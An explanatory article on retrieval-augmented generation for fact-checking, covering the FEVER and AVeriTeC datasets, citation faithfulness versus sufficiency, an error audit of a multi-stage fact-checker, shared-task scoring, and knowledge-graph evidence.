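# Retrieval-augmented generation for interpretable fact-checking

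## Fact-checking with retrieved evidence, and what counts as an explanation

Fact-checking means assessing whether a claim is true. Newspapers, magazines and book publishers check their own texts before publication, and organisations such as PolitiFact check what public figures say. Checking one claim can take a professional hours or even days, so researchers have tried to automate parts of the work, lately with large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and generate text. A common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for outside material and adds it to the model's input. People describe such systems as interpretable because anyone can read the passages the model received. But the word "interpretable" covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others.

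### From a claim to a justified verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into stages. The first is choosing a claim to check. "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" is worth checking and "water is wet" is not, while "I woke up at 7 am today" is uncheckable because nobody can collect the evidence. The system then searches for evidence, which may be text, tables, images or database entries, and reaches a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Some datasets add a label for conflicting evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems take their sources as given. Such a verdict describes how a claim relates to the evidence, so it can be no more reliable than that evidence.

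The last stage is justification. Professional fact-checkers have to convince readers of their interpretation, and calling a claim false is often not enough. Some automated systems highlight the words in the evidence that the model weighted most heavily, others derive the verdict from logical rules that a person can follow, and others write a short summary. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which presents a system that writes whole fact-checking articles, notes that this stage has had less attention than the verdict. The neglect matters because the tools are expected to support human decisions, and the person deciding needs the reasons for a verdict as well as the verdict. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, a review of 199 papers by Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), describes the systems as this kind of support, not as autonomous judges of truth.

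A language model can give a verdict without searching, using only parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in its parameters during training. The verdict then comes with no page, author or date that a reader could look up. Asking the model for a source does not fix this, because it can generate a plausible web address from the same parameters.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG as a way to join parametric knowledge to a store of readable text. Their basic formula is

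p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In fact-checking, x is the claim, y is a possible verdict and z is one passage from the store. The term p(z | x) is the weight the retriever, or search component, gives passage z for this claim. The term p(y | x, z) is the probability the generator, or language model, assigns to verdict y given the claim and passage z. The formula is an approximation because the sum covers only the few passages with the highest weights, five or ten during training.

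Suppose the retriever gives passage A a weight of 0.7 and passage B a weight of 0.3, and the generator assigns "supported" a probability of 0.9 with A and 0.2 with B. The probability of "supported" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Passage A accounts for 0.63 of the 0.69, so the arithmetic seems to show where the verdict came from.

The original system searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it labelled 72.5% of claims correctly, compared with 64.0% for the same generator without retrieval. Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that people can read and edit the stored text. In one test, they asked the system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between two dated copies of Wikipedia. With the copy that matched the date, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. With the copies swapped, it named 12% of one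 set of leaders correctly and 4% of the other, so the answers to these questions depended largely on the retrieved text.

Retrieved text did not determine every answer. On another set of questions, the system was correct 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues spread over the documents, others from parametric knowledge. When the system wrote about Hemingway, the generator needed a document to start the title *The Sun Also Rises* but could finish it without one. The term p(y | x, z) therefore reflects both the passage and the generator's parametric knowledge. A high value may mean that passage z establishes the verdict, or that the generator would have given the same verdict after reading almost any passage. The 0.63 in the worked example is consistent with either explanation.

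Most later systems have also dropped the sum. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the system joins all retrieved documents into one long input and the model answers once, with probability p(y | x, R(x)), where R(x) is the set of retrieved documents. The passages remain readable, but the calculation no longer includes a separate share for each one.

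### One claim, three facts

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, constructed a claim that shows what a fact-checker has to assemble: "The founder of Acme was born in France." No single passage in their example settles it. The system needs three:

1. Mira founded Acme.
2. Mira was born in Alder.
3. Alder is a city in France.

The passage about Alder is the hardest to find because it mentions neither Acme nor a founder and shares only the word "France" with the claim. If the search succeeds, all three passages enter the evidence packet, the limited set of passages given to the judge, which is the model that returns the verdict. The queries, retrieved items, selected packet and citations together form the retrieval trace.

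A knowledge graph stores the same facts in another form. It links entities, such as people and places, by named relations. One fact in the graph is a triple, written as subject, relation, object: (Mira, founded, Acme), (Mira, born in, Alder), (Alder, city in, France). A relation path is a sequence of relations that leads from one entity to another, and here it runs from the company to the country:

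Acme ← founded — Mira — born in → Alder — city in → France

The path shows the order of the inference, which the reader would otherwise have to work out from the list of passages, but it omits the wording, date and authorship of the sources. A model trained mostly on ordinary prose may also need further training to handle paths. Developers can use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples that pair a written instruction with the desired response. For example, the instruction might be to decide whether some triples support a claim, and the desired response might be "supported".

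### Two datasets

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is one of two collections of labelled claims that provide much of the evidence about these systems. Annotators wrote its 185,445 short claims from sentences in Wikipedia, deliberately altering many of them. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. About one claim in six needs evidence from several sentences, and 12% need evidence from more than one page. For example, to confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a system has to combine a page on the riots with a page on Los Angeles County.

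FEVER scores evidence along with verdicts. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but only 31.87% when they also required the right evidence. More than a third of its correct labels therefore lacked the annotated evidence. Some of those labels may have relied on valid evidence that the annotators missed, since ordinary annotators found only 72% of the evidence that more thorough ones did.

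The claims in FEVER are artificial, whereas *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions, answered them using a search tool restricted to web pages older than the claim, and gave a verdict. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and these questions and answers, gave a second verdict and wrote a justification. The two verdicts differed for about a quarter of the claims. New annotators repeated the work on these, and claims still in dispute were discarded. AVeriTeC also adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. This verdict includes cherry-picked claims, which are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

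AVeriTeC also credits a verdict only if the evidence is good enough. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes how the organisers of that year's competition used a language model to compare each system's evidence with the annotators', and counted a verdict only if the evidence scored above a threshold. According to the leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winner scored 0.33, using openly available models and at most a minute per claim. The ranking depends on how the evidence is judged, since under the older measure, which matched the text of questions and answers, the winner scored 0.41 and the fifth-placed system scored 0.49.

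Accuracy is easy to misread, because a correct verdict is weak proof that evidence produced it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 53.2% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims with no evidence, while a system that gave the same model stored web articles reached 72.4%. But 61% of those claims are labelled "refuted", so always answering "refuted" would have beaten the model without evidence. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that, on a dataset of climate claims from social media, a model trained only on the claims and their labels reached 61.8% accuracy, ahead of strong systems that read retrieved evidence. They suspect that the wording of the claims reveals the labels. Good evidence still helped in their study, adding 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved passages with annotated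 ones.

### Four questions inside "interpretable"

A reader who asks for an interpretable fact-checker may want to know whether they can see the evidence, whether it supports the verdict, whether the model used it, or whether seeing it helps them.

A retrieval trace recorded by the software shows which passages the model could see. A list of links written by the model may not show this. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that commercial systems may generate URLs from parametric knowledge without having visited the pages. Even a genuine trace explains little by itself. Guo and colleagues call displaying the retrieved evidence "a rather weak baseline" for justification, because it omits the assumptions and reasoning that lead from the passages to the verdict.

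Support has two parts, citation correctness and sufficiency. A citation is correct if the cited source supports the statement it is attached to. The evidence is sufficient if, taken together, it is enough to settle the claim. Suppose the search misses the passage about Alder, and the judge writes that Mira founded Acme, citing passage 1, and that she was born in Alder, citing passage 2. Both citations are correct, but the evidence is insufficient because nothing in it places Alder in France. *SURE-RAG* (2026) found that a checker that assessed the retrieved passages as a set judged sufficiency better than methods that scored passages one at a time. The judge's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) distinguish a passage that establishes the whole claim from one that establishes only "a needed premise". They also forbid the use of memorised knowledge,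 though they cannot guarantee that a model will comply.

How much evidence is enough also depends on what a reader may take for granted. Under FEVER's strict guidelines, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. AVeriTeC allows more common sense in justifications, such as inferring that if 33% of a group had received a vaccine by 31 January, 50% by 1 February is unlikely. Readers would ask for the third passage when Mira's birthplace is Alder, but few would if it were Paris.

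Whether a citation is faithful depends partly on how the model produced the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. In their example, a model cites a document for the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so comparing the citation with the document cannot distinguish them.

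An obvious test is to change the evidence. If an experimenter edits passage 3 to place Alder in Belgium and the verdict stays "supported", that is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the passage made no difference. Wallat and colleagues allow that a model that relied on a document may turn to other evidence, or to parametric knowledge, once the document changes. The unchanged verdict shows that the passage was unnecessary after the edit, which doesn't quite establish that the model ignored it before.

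"Faithfulness" and "sufficiency" each have more than one meaning in this literature. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for whether citations support an answer, which is closer to correctness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explains a second technical meaning of "sufficiency", in which words highlighted as important are sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. This describes the model's behaviour, and a model can repeat a prediction from words that would not be enough for a careful reader to reach a verdict.

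In Sun's account, an explanation has plausibility if it appears coherent and understandable, and utility if it helps users reach a goal. In fact-checking, that goal is to accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones. A plausible explanation can lack utility. For example, a fluent paragraph about Mira's childhood in Alder might convince readers whether or not the packet supports it, and so encourage overreliance, the acceptance of wrong output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

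The Acme claim can receive the verdict "supported" in at least four ways, and the label looks the same each time.

| What happened | Citations correct | Evidence sufficient | Evidence used | Claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge combined all three passages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Alder passage was missing, and the judge supplied that fact from parametric knowledge | Yes | No | In part | Yes |
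| All three passages were present, but the verdict came from parametric knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The judge combined all three passages, but the source on Mira's birthplace was wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Which failure matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to settle this one claim can do so by reading the three passages, whatever caused the judge's verdict, so sufficient evidence from reliable sources may matter more to them than faithfulness. But someone deciding whether to trust the system with future claims needs to know whether its verdicts are based on the evidence. Faithful evidence can also be too long to be useful. The packets used by Pavlíček and colleagues hold up to eight passages and 16,000 characters, and a hurried reader may miss the three sentences that matter.

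A case from their evaluation shows that a trace can contradict its own verdict. The FEVER claim was that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that refuted this. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as the verdict. An automatic check found that no passage backed this label and changed it to "not enough information", which was still wrong even though the trace showed all the evidence needed.

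### What each kind of study can establish

System evaluations run a fact-checker on a dataset and compare its verdicts and evidence with the annotators'. They can measure accuracy, citation correctness and, where the annotations are complete enough, sufficiency. As the climate claims showed, they cannot establish whether the model used the evidence. Training comparisons train a model with and without some kind of evidence and measure the difference. This shows whether the training helped but not, on its own, what the model relies on for a given claim.

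To test whether a model used a source, researchers have to intervene. *ProvenAI* (2026) compares the answer with a reference answer and the cited titles with the annotated ones. In a separate test, it removes each document to see whether the answer or the citations change. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace a fact throughout the retrieved passages and check whether the answer gives the old or the new value. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats an experiment by Wallat and colleagues that plants text in the passages, and adds a control. Researchers can also take measurements inside the model to look for the route by which a source might affect the output, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) does for citation generation.

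None of these designs involves a reader. Human ratings can establish plausibility, but measuring utility requires a task in which some verdicts are wrong and participants must decide which to accept. Field studies add conditions that laboratory tasks leave out, such as deadlines, editors, and claims whose correct verdict nobody has yet established.

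## How a text-based fact-checker works, and where its errors arise

A text-based fact-checker narrows thousands or millions of passages down to a handful, and a language model then gives a verdict. The passage that settles the claim can drop out at any stage, and the model can give the wrong verdict even when it receives that passage. To tell these failures apart, Pavlíček and colleagues built a fact-checker that saves the output of every stage. Most of its parts are standard, so it also shows how such systems generally work.

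### From the claim to the evidence packet

The search usually begins with keywords. The most common method is BM25, a formula that scores each passage by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the last, and long passages are scored lower because they contain more words of every kind. Pavlíček and colleagues remove common words from the claim and accept any passage that contains at least one of the remaining words. In the Acme example, the passage about Alder matches on the word "France", but so does every other passage that mentions France. A reader can check a keyword match by finding the matching words in the passage.

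Embedding search looks for similar meaning instead. A small neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers (768 in this system), and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The search ranks passages by how closely their lists match the claim's. Unlike BM25, it can connect "founder" with "set up the company". However, the similarity score doesn't give readers particular words to check. The encoder may also have learned from the test data, so the team chose a version whose supervised training excluded FEVER.

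The two searches produce two rankings with scores on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only the positions:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + r(d))

Here d is a passage, r(d) is its position in one ranking, counted from zero, and the sum runs over the rankings in which it appears. Three invented passages show the effect:

| Passage | Position in keyword ranking | Position in embedding ranking | Fused score |
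|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 1/60 + 1/69 = 0.0312 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| C | not found | 0 | 1/60 = 0.0167 |

Passage B gets the highest combined score without coming first in either ranking. The constant 60 makes the difference between neighbouring positions small, so appearing in both rankings matters more than leading one of them. A passage in fortieth place in both would score 2/99 = 0.0202 and still beat passage C. This can make it harder to check a claim that needs several facts, since one of the necessary passages may resemble the claim in only one way. Anyone with the two rankings can redo the arithmetic and see why a passage rose or fell.

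The system keeps at most 40 candidates from each search and reranks them with a cross-encoder, which processes the claim and a candidate together. This is more precise than the embedding search, which encodes them separately, but too slow for millions of passages. The system then fills the evidence packet in the new order, with at most 2,400 characters per passage.

If the system saves the candidate passages as well as the packet, a reader can search the discarded passages for conflicting evidence. A researcher with annotated evidence can also find the stage at which the system lost each necessary passage.

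### The verdict and the rules that can overrule it

The judge returns more than a label. Its reply also contains a stance for each passage (whether it supports or refutes the claim) with a confidence, a list of cited passages, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification. A program then applies four rules:

1. A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage to which the judge gave the matching stance with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
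2. A verdict of supported needs the judge to have reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
3. If the judge found passages on both sides, the verdict must be conflicting evidence, and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
4. If the claim contains a reporting expression such as "said", "declared" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what, and when.

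When a verdict fails a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". The rules make the output easier to trace because each remaining verdict has a passage attached. But all except the fourth check only whether the judge's reply is self-consistent. The fourth checks it against the passages, and relies on a language model to read them.

### Earlier ways of writing the justification

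Several older systems produced justifications by summarising a fact-check article that a journalist had already written, but no such article exists for a new claim. In 2024, Zeng and Gao measured in *JustiLM* how much these articles had helped. They trained two existing summarisers on fact-check articles and then gave them retrieved documents instead. One summariser's score for word overlap with the journalists' own justifications fell from 62.1 to 47.2, and the other's fell from 35.0 to 19.3.

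The researchers' own system writes its justifications from 20 retrieved chunks of 100 words each and uses fact-check articles only during training. One training signal rewards the search component for finding documents that resemble the article, and another trains the language model to write more like it would have if given the article itself. The best version, with 30 training examples and about 3 billion parameters, scored 36.7 on word overlap, compared with 31.9 for the same base system without these signals and 39.7 for GPT-4, a much larger model. GPT-4 had a clearer lead on factual agreement with the journalists' justifications, scoring 25.0 to the system's 14.8.

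Both measures compare the generated text with a journalist's text. Neither tests whether the retrieved documents support the generated text, so a system could score well by writing what fact-checkers usually write. Zeng and Gao also did not have professional fact-checkers evaluate the output, which they acknowledge as a gap.

*Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RAFTS, which selects 20 documents with BM25 and narrows them to five with a trained reranker. A language model then uses the five documents to write one argument for the claim and one against it. To produce a verdict, the model is given the two arguments and some worked examples, but not the documents. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, RAFTS beat the best earlier method on all three datasets. On a dataset of claims from fact-checking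 sites, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.573, compared with 0.539 for the best earlier method.

Because of the extra step, the model does not read the documents when it chooses the verdict. If the opposing argument misstates a document, the list of documents will still look sound, so the trace needs to include the arguments. RAFTS also generates its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation cannot have caused it. These explanations scored 0.96 or higher for factuality on an automatic scorer, but those from plain GPT-3.5 scored at least 0.94, so the scores hardly distinguish the methods.

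### Systems that search more than once

Pavlíček and colleagues give their judge source passages. A separate component, the search controller, writes the questions and intermediate answers and decides what to search for and when to stop. They compared five controllers, which differ in the computation they need and in what they leave for a reader to inspect. The last column gives the average number of language-model calls per claim with small evidence stores, across the three datasets.

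| Controller | How it searches | What it adds to the trace | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Searches once, using the claim as the query | Nothing beyond the rankings and packet | 1.0–1.1 |
| Adaptive gate | After a search, the model states whether the packet is sufficient and, if not, what is missing; at most three rounds | Sufficiency decisions and follow-up queries | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question ledger | The model writes up to three questions, searches for each, and follows up on those still open | A list of questions marked answered or open | 4.4–4.6 |
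| Dependency plan | The model plans up to four steps and puts each answer into the next query | Intermediate answers, each with a quotation that a program has checked | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | The model chooses among searching, reading and reranking | A log of actions and of the passages it read | 4.3–7.2 |

For the Acme claim, the gate could detect that no evidence places Alder in a country and trigger a search for it. The dependency plan would identify Acme's founder before searching for that person's birthplace. The plan's trace comes closest to an argument a reader can follow.

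Yet most of this additional material never reaches the judge. With the gate, the ledger and the agent, the judge receives only the claim and the final passages. In these cases, a list of answered questions records only how the system searched, though it may look like the reasoning behind the verdict. Only the dependency plan includes the accepted chain of answers in the judge's prompt.

More searching can also remove evidence, because the system selects the packet again whenever new candidates arrive, and a new passage can replace one needed to check the claim. A reader who sees a necessary passage in an early round cannot assume that the judge received it.

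### Errors that remain when the evidence is easy to find

The audit by Pavlíček and colleagues covers 293 claims, with 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to cause errors in automated systems. The main judge was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, a small model the team ran on its own hardware.

The search step was first made almost trivial. The FEVER store held 46 passages and the FEVER 2.0 store 52, all taken from the annotated evidence. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten of the annotators' questions and answers. Nearly any search would succeed under these conditions, so most remaining errors would come from later stages.

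A single pass with both kinds of search put a complete set of annotated evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims with such evidence, but accuracy was only 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on these AVeriTeC claims. When each verdict counted equally, however, the system scored 57.6%, compared with 25% for always answering "refuted".

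The most common error was returning "not enough information" for claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. This happened with 34 claims, and for 33 of them the packet contained the complete evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33, while a validation rule replaced the judge's decision on the other 18. Because the final output is the same in both cases, anyone who saw only the final verdicts would have attributed all 33 errors to the judge.

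The Labor Day claim, where the judge's verdict contradicted its reasoning, is one of the 18. The same contradiction occurred in four other claims, always with "supported" as the verdict and "refuted" in the reasoning. The first rule caught all five but could only replace the verdict with an abstention. Taking the verdict from the passage stances would have given the right answer every time.

The most harmful rule was the check on reported statements. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which matched the annotators' label. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date. The word "declared" triggered the check, which rejected a correct refutation that was based on a passage reporting no confirmed cases on that date. Another claim, "35% of revenue goes to states", triggered the check because the software treated the noun "states" as a verb.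 Pavlíček and colleagues accept that this is a fault in one implementation. But the fault would have been hard to find without the verdicts from before the rules were applied, because its effect looked like that of an overcautious judge.

The judge's 15 abstentions seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators'. For example, it abstained on the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, although the evidence described it as science fiction. A reader might agree with that abstention, since a film can belong to both genres. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated source, but the judge treated this as leaving open whether the event had happened. In another, it failed to divide two numbers to check a percentage. The team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to propose these categories, and nobody validated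 them independently, so they are only suggestive.

The team gave identical packets to ten models from eight families to see whether the small judge was unusual. Every model abstained on some of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter judge abstained on the fewest, 17, and another model on the most, 82. Eight of the ten models produced contradictions between verdict and stances. In this comparison, the validation rules removed 57 correct verdicts and created 22 correct ones. The team did not check whether the packets contained complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been reasonable.

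### Searching full collections

The same claims became much harder when the system had to search complete collections. These held 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55 million from archived web pages. Single-pass accuracy fell by 19.0 percentage points on FEVER, 17.2 on FEVER 2.0 and 29.0 on AVeriTeC. For claims with annotated evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues recorded the first point at which that evidence was missing:

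| Errors on claims with annotated evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence absent from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Present, but not among the candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Among the candidates, but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC, the small stores contained the annotators' answers, while the full collections contained the pages the annotators had cited. With the full collections, evidence counted as complete if the packet included at least one passage from every cited page, even if it was the wrong passage.

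All the additional errors in the table come from AVeriTeC. The archive held every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims with cited pages, and the packet included them all for only six. Gaps in the archive don't fully explain the errors, because correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 even among the 39 claims whose pages were all in the archive.

With all of Wikipedia, almost all of the drop in accuracy was on claims labelled "not enough information", which the table leaves out because they have no annotated evidence. The system was right on 49 of these 65 claims with the small stores and on 14 with all of Wikipedia. The claims were easy with the small stores because 39 of them had nothing in the store about their subject. When related pages were available, the judge usually chose "supported" or "refuted". The team did not check whether the passages justified those verdicts, so it is unclear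 how often the judge was wrong and how often the label was doubtful.

Extra searching did not recover the lost accuracy. The ledger changed the judge's packet for about four in five claims, but it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. The gate gained between one and four points in a later run that kept one copy of the model loaded throughout. The tool agent scored 4 points higher than a single pass on FEVER and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but 5 lower on FEVER 2.0, and none of these differences was statistically clear. On 714 new Wikipedia claims it scored 1.5 points lower, with an uncertainty range from 5.2 lower to 2.1 higher. The dependency plan had already lost 14 to 23 points with the small stores, partly through technical failures, so the team did not run it on the full collections.

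The agent also produced the longest trace and the poorest packets. On FEVER, it found complete evidence for 48 claims but passed it to the judge for only 43, while a single pass did so for 54. A longer search record therefore doesn't mean the verdict had better support. A small model ran the search in these tests, and a larger one might plan better and discard less evidence.

### The AVeriTeC competitions

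Public competitions compare many more designs, though in less detail. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first AVeriTeC competition attracted 21 submissions and that the winner scored 63%. The winning score fell to 33% the next year, but the claims, the permitted models and the scoring had all changed, so the drop does not mean that systems got worse.

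Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, explain how the organisers' language model scored each system's evidence. It split the annotators' evidence into single facts and checked how many of them the system's evidence supported:

recall = reference facts supported by the retrieved evidence / all reference facts

The evidence recall threshold for a verdict to count was 0.5. This prevents a system from scoring by guesswork alone but does not guarantee that it has found enough evidence. If a claim depends on three facts and the system finds two, recall is 0.67 and the verdict counts, even though the missing fact may determine whether the claim is true.

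The organisers also asked people, mostly members of the competing teams, to judge samples of the evidence. These raters found nearly 80% of the samples mostly or very relevant to the claim. But when they concluded that the evidence was not enough for a verdict, the system's answer matched theirs in only 24% of cases and was "supported" or "refuted" in 70%. The new score had a correlation of about 0.4 with the raters' estimates of how much of the reference evidence a system had found, while the old score had almost no correlation with them.

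No team scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or on those with conflicting evidence. These made up only 6% of the test claims, so ignoring them barely lowered a system's overall score, and some systems never gave these verdicts. The overall score therefore gives readers little assurance that a system will report when evidence is insufficient or conflicting.

The winning system used the claim as its query, like the single pass in the audit. But the organisers had done much of the difficult searching before any team began, building each claim's document collection from many queries, some based on the annotators' questions and answers. In a test on 20 claims, searching the web with the claim alone found complete evidence for six, while the organisers' full set of queries found it for 19. The winning result therefore does not prove that one search is enough on the open web.

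AVeriTeC is still used as a benchmark. For example, *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) tests fact-checking agents on 491 of its development claims. The 2026 competition switched to claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 0.5455, compared with 0.1136 for the organisers' baseline. This score is not comparable with the previous year's 33% because the evidence threshold was 0.3 instead of 0.5.

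The winning team, HUMANE, found that some entries in the supplied collection were empty, mostly because of login pages and other access restrictions. It loaded the pages in an automated browser and obtained 24.4% more text about the claims' wording. Evidence can therefore be lost before any search begins, and a trace that starts with the query will not show the loss. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports that the third-placed system needed only one language-model call per claim and one reverse image search per picture.

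### Scoring a system that may decline to answer

Ordinary accuracy gives a system no credit for holding back when its evidence is poor. Selective fact-checking allows it to decline and reports separately how often it answers and how often those answers are right. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, defines three measures for claims that are either true or false:

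- standard accuracy = correct verdicts / all claims
- coverage = claims answered / all claims
- selective accuracy = correct verdicts / claims answered

Standard accuracy is coverage (the share of claims the system answers) multiplied by selective accuracy (its accuracy on those claims). A system can raise its selective accuracy by answering only the easiest claims, so *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats neither measure as sufficient alone. Developers can often adjust the balance between them, for instance through a confidence threshold that determines how many claims the system declines, as in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026).

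Yang tested an agent that could search the web and academic papers, run code, and answer "uncertain". It answered 89 of 95 claims (93.7% coverage) and got 87 right, which is 97.8% of the claims it answered (selective accuracy) and 91.6% of all claims (standard accuracy). The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 claims and got 93 right. Both systems gave two wrong verdicts, so declining six claims did not reduce errors compared with ordinary web search. The test was also too easy to reveal much, since the model scored 96.8% without any tools.

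The agent labeled five of the six claims it declined to answer as resting on web pages, news or forums. Yang may be right that this reflects caution about weak sources, but most of the claims the agent answered had the same label.

The validation rules also look better by the same measures. On AVeriTeC with the small stores, the rules withdrew 18 verdicts, nine right and nine wrong, and standard accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. But the counts Pavlíček and colleagues report imply that accuracy rose from 68 out of 87 (78%) to 59 out of 69 (86%) among claims with a verdict other than "not enough information".

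Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether a person checks the withdrawn claims. If nobody does, nine correct verdicts are lost. If someone does, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* points out that the result that matters is the combined result of the system and the person. The same paper raises doubts about whether current models decline at the right moments, citing work on question answering in which large models tended to give wrong answers when the evidence was insufficient, while small ones abstained or erred even when it was sufficient.

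### The same packet, a different verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single pass on the small stores a second time. The judge received identical input for all 293 claims, with settings meant to make its output repeatable, but its verdict changed for 20 of them. Seven verdicts went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely changed. In a similar repeat on the full collections, 32 verdicts changed. The server may have caused these changes by reusing stored calculations from earlier requests, but the team did not test this. The problem does not occur in every repeat, since two consecutive runs on the 714 new claims gave identical replies for all of them.

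The team therefore treats differences of up to four points between methods as too small to interpret. The consequence is more serious for a reader of the trace, because an explanation based only on the evidence packet would fit one verdict or the other but could not account for why those 20 verdicts changed. The claim, passages and instructions were the same in both runs, so the cause was outside the packet.

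Losing evidence also had little effect on the number of correct verdicts. On FEVER, moving from the small store to all of Wikipedia reduced the number of packets with complete evidence from 65 to 54, but correct verdicts on the same 66 claims fell only from 57 to 56. Keyword search alone delivered complete evidence for 11 fewer claims than the combined search, but its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 66% compared with 62%. The judge may have found other valid passages that the annotators had not marked, or relied on parametric knowledge. The saved record looks the same in both cases. It can show that a passage was lost during reranking, but not whether the judge needed it or why the judge reached its verdict.

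The exact numbers also call for caution because the team had used all 293 claims while developing the system, and had read its errors on some of them when writing earlier rules, since switched off. The 714 new claims provide a partial check. Single-pass accuracy on them was 63.4% for FEVER and 52.4% for FEVER 2.0, close to the 62.0% and 57.0% on the original claims with the same collection. There is no such check for AVeriTeC or for the small stores, so the split between 15 abstentions by the judge and 18 imposed by the rules is still based on one small model and on claims the team already knew.

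## Evidence drawn from knowledge graphs and tables

A text passage usually contains more than the fact a claim depends on, so the reader has to work out which words matter. Evidence from a knowledge graph is shorter, and a program can check parts of it. But using this evidence works only if the graph contains the necessary facts and the system can find them.

### From a claim to a path

Checking starts with entity linking, which matches the names in a claim to entries in the graph. For "The founder of Acme was born in France", the linker should return the entries for Acme and France, but it cannot return Mira or Alder because the claim doesn't mention them.

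The system then retrieves triples. The simplest method collects every triple that contains a linked entity. Here it finds (Mira, founded, Acme) and (Alder, city in, France), the latter among perhaps thousands of other triples about France. It misses (Mira, born in, Alder), which contains neither Acme nor France. A system can recover the full path from Acme through Mira and Alder to France by searching again from new entities such as Mira, or by searching outwards from Acme and France until the two searches meet.

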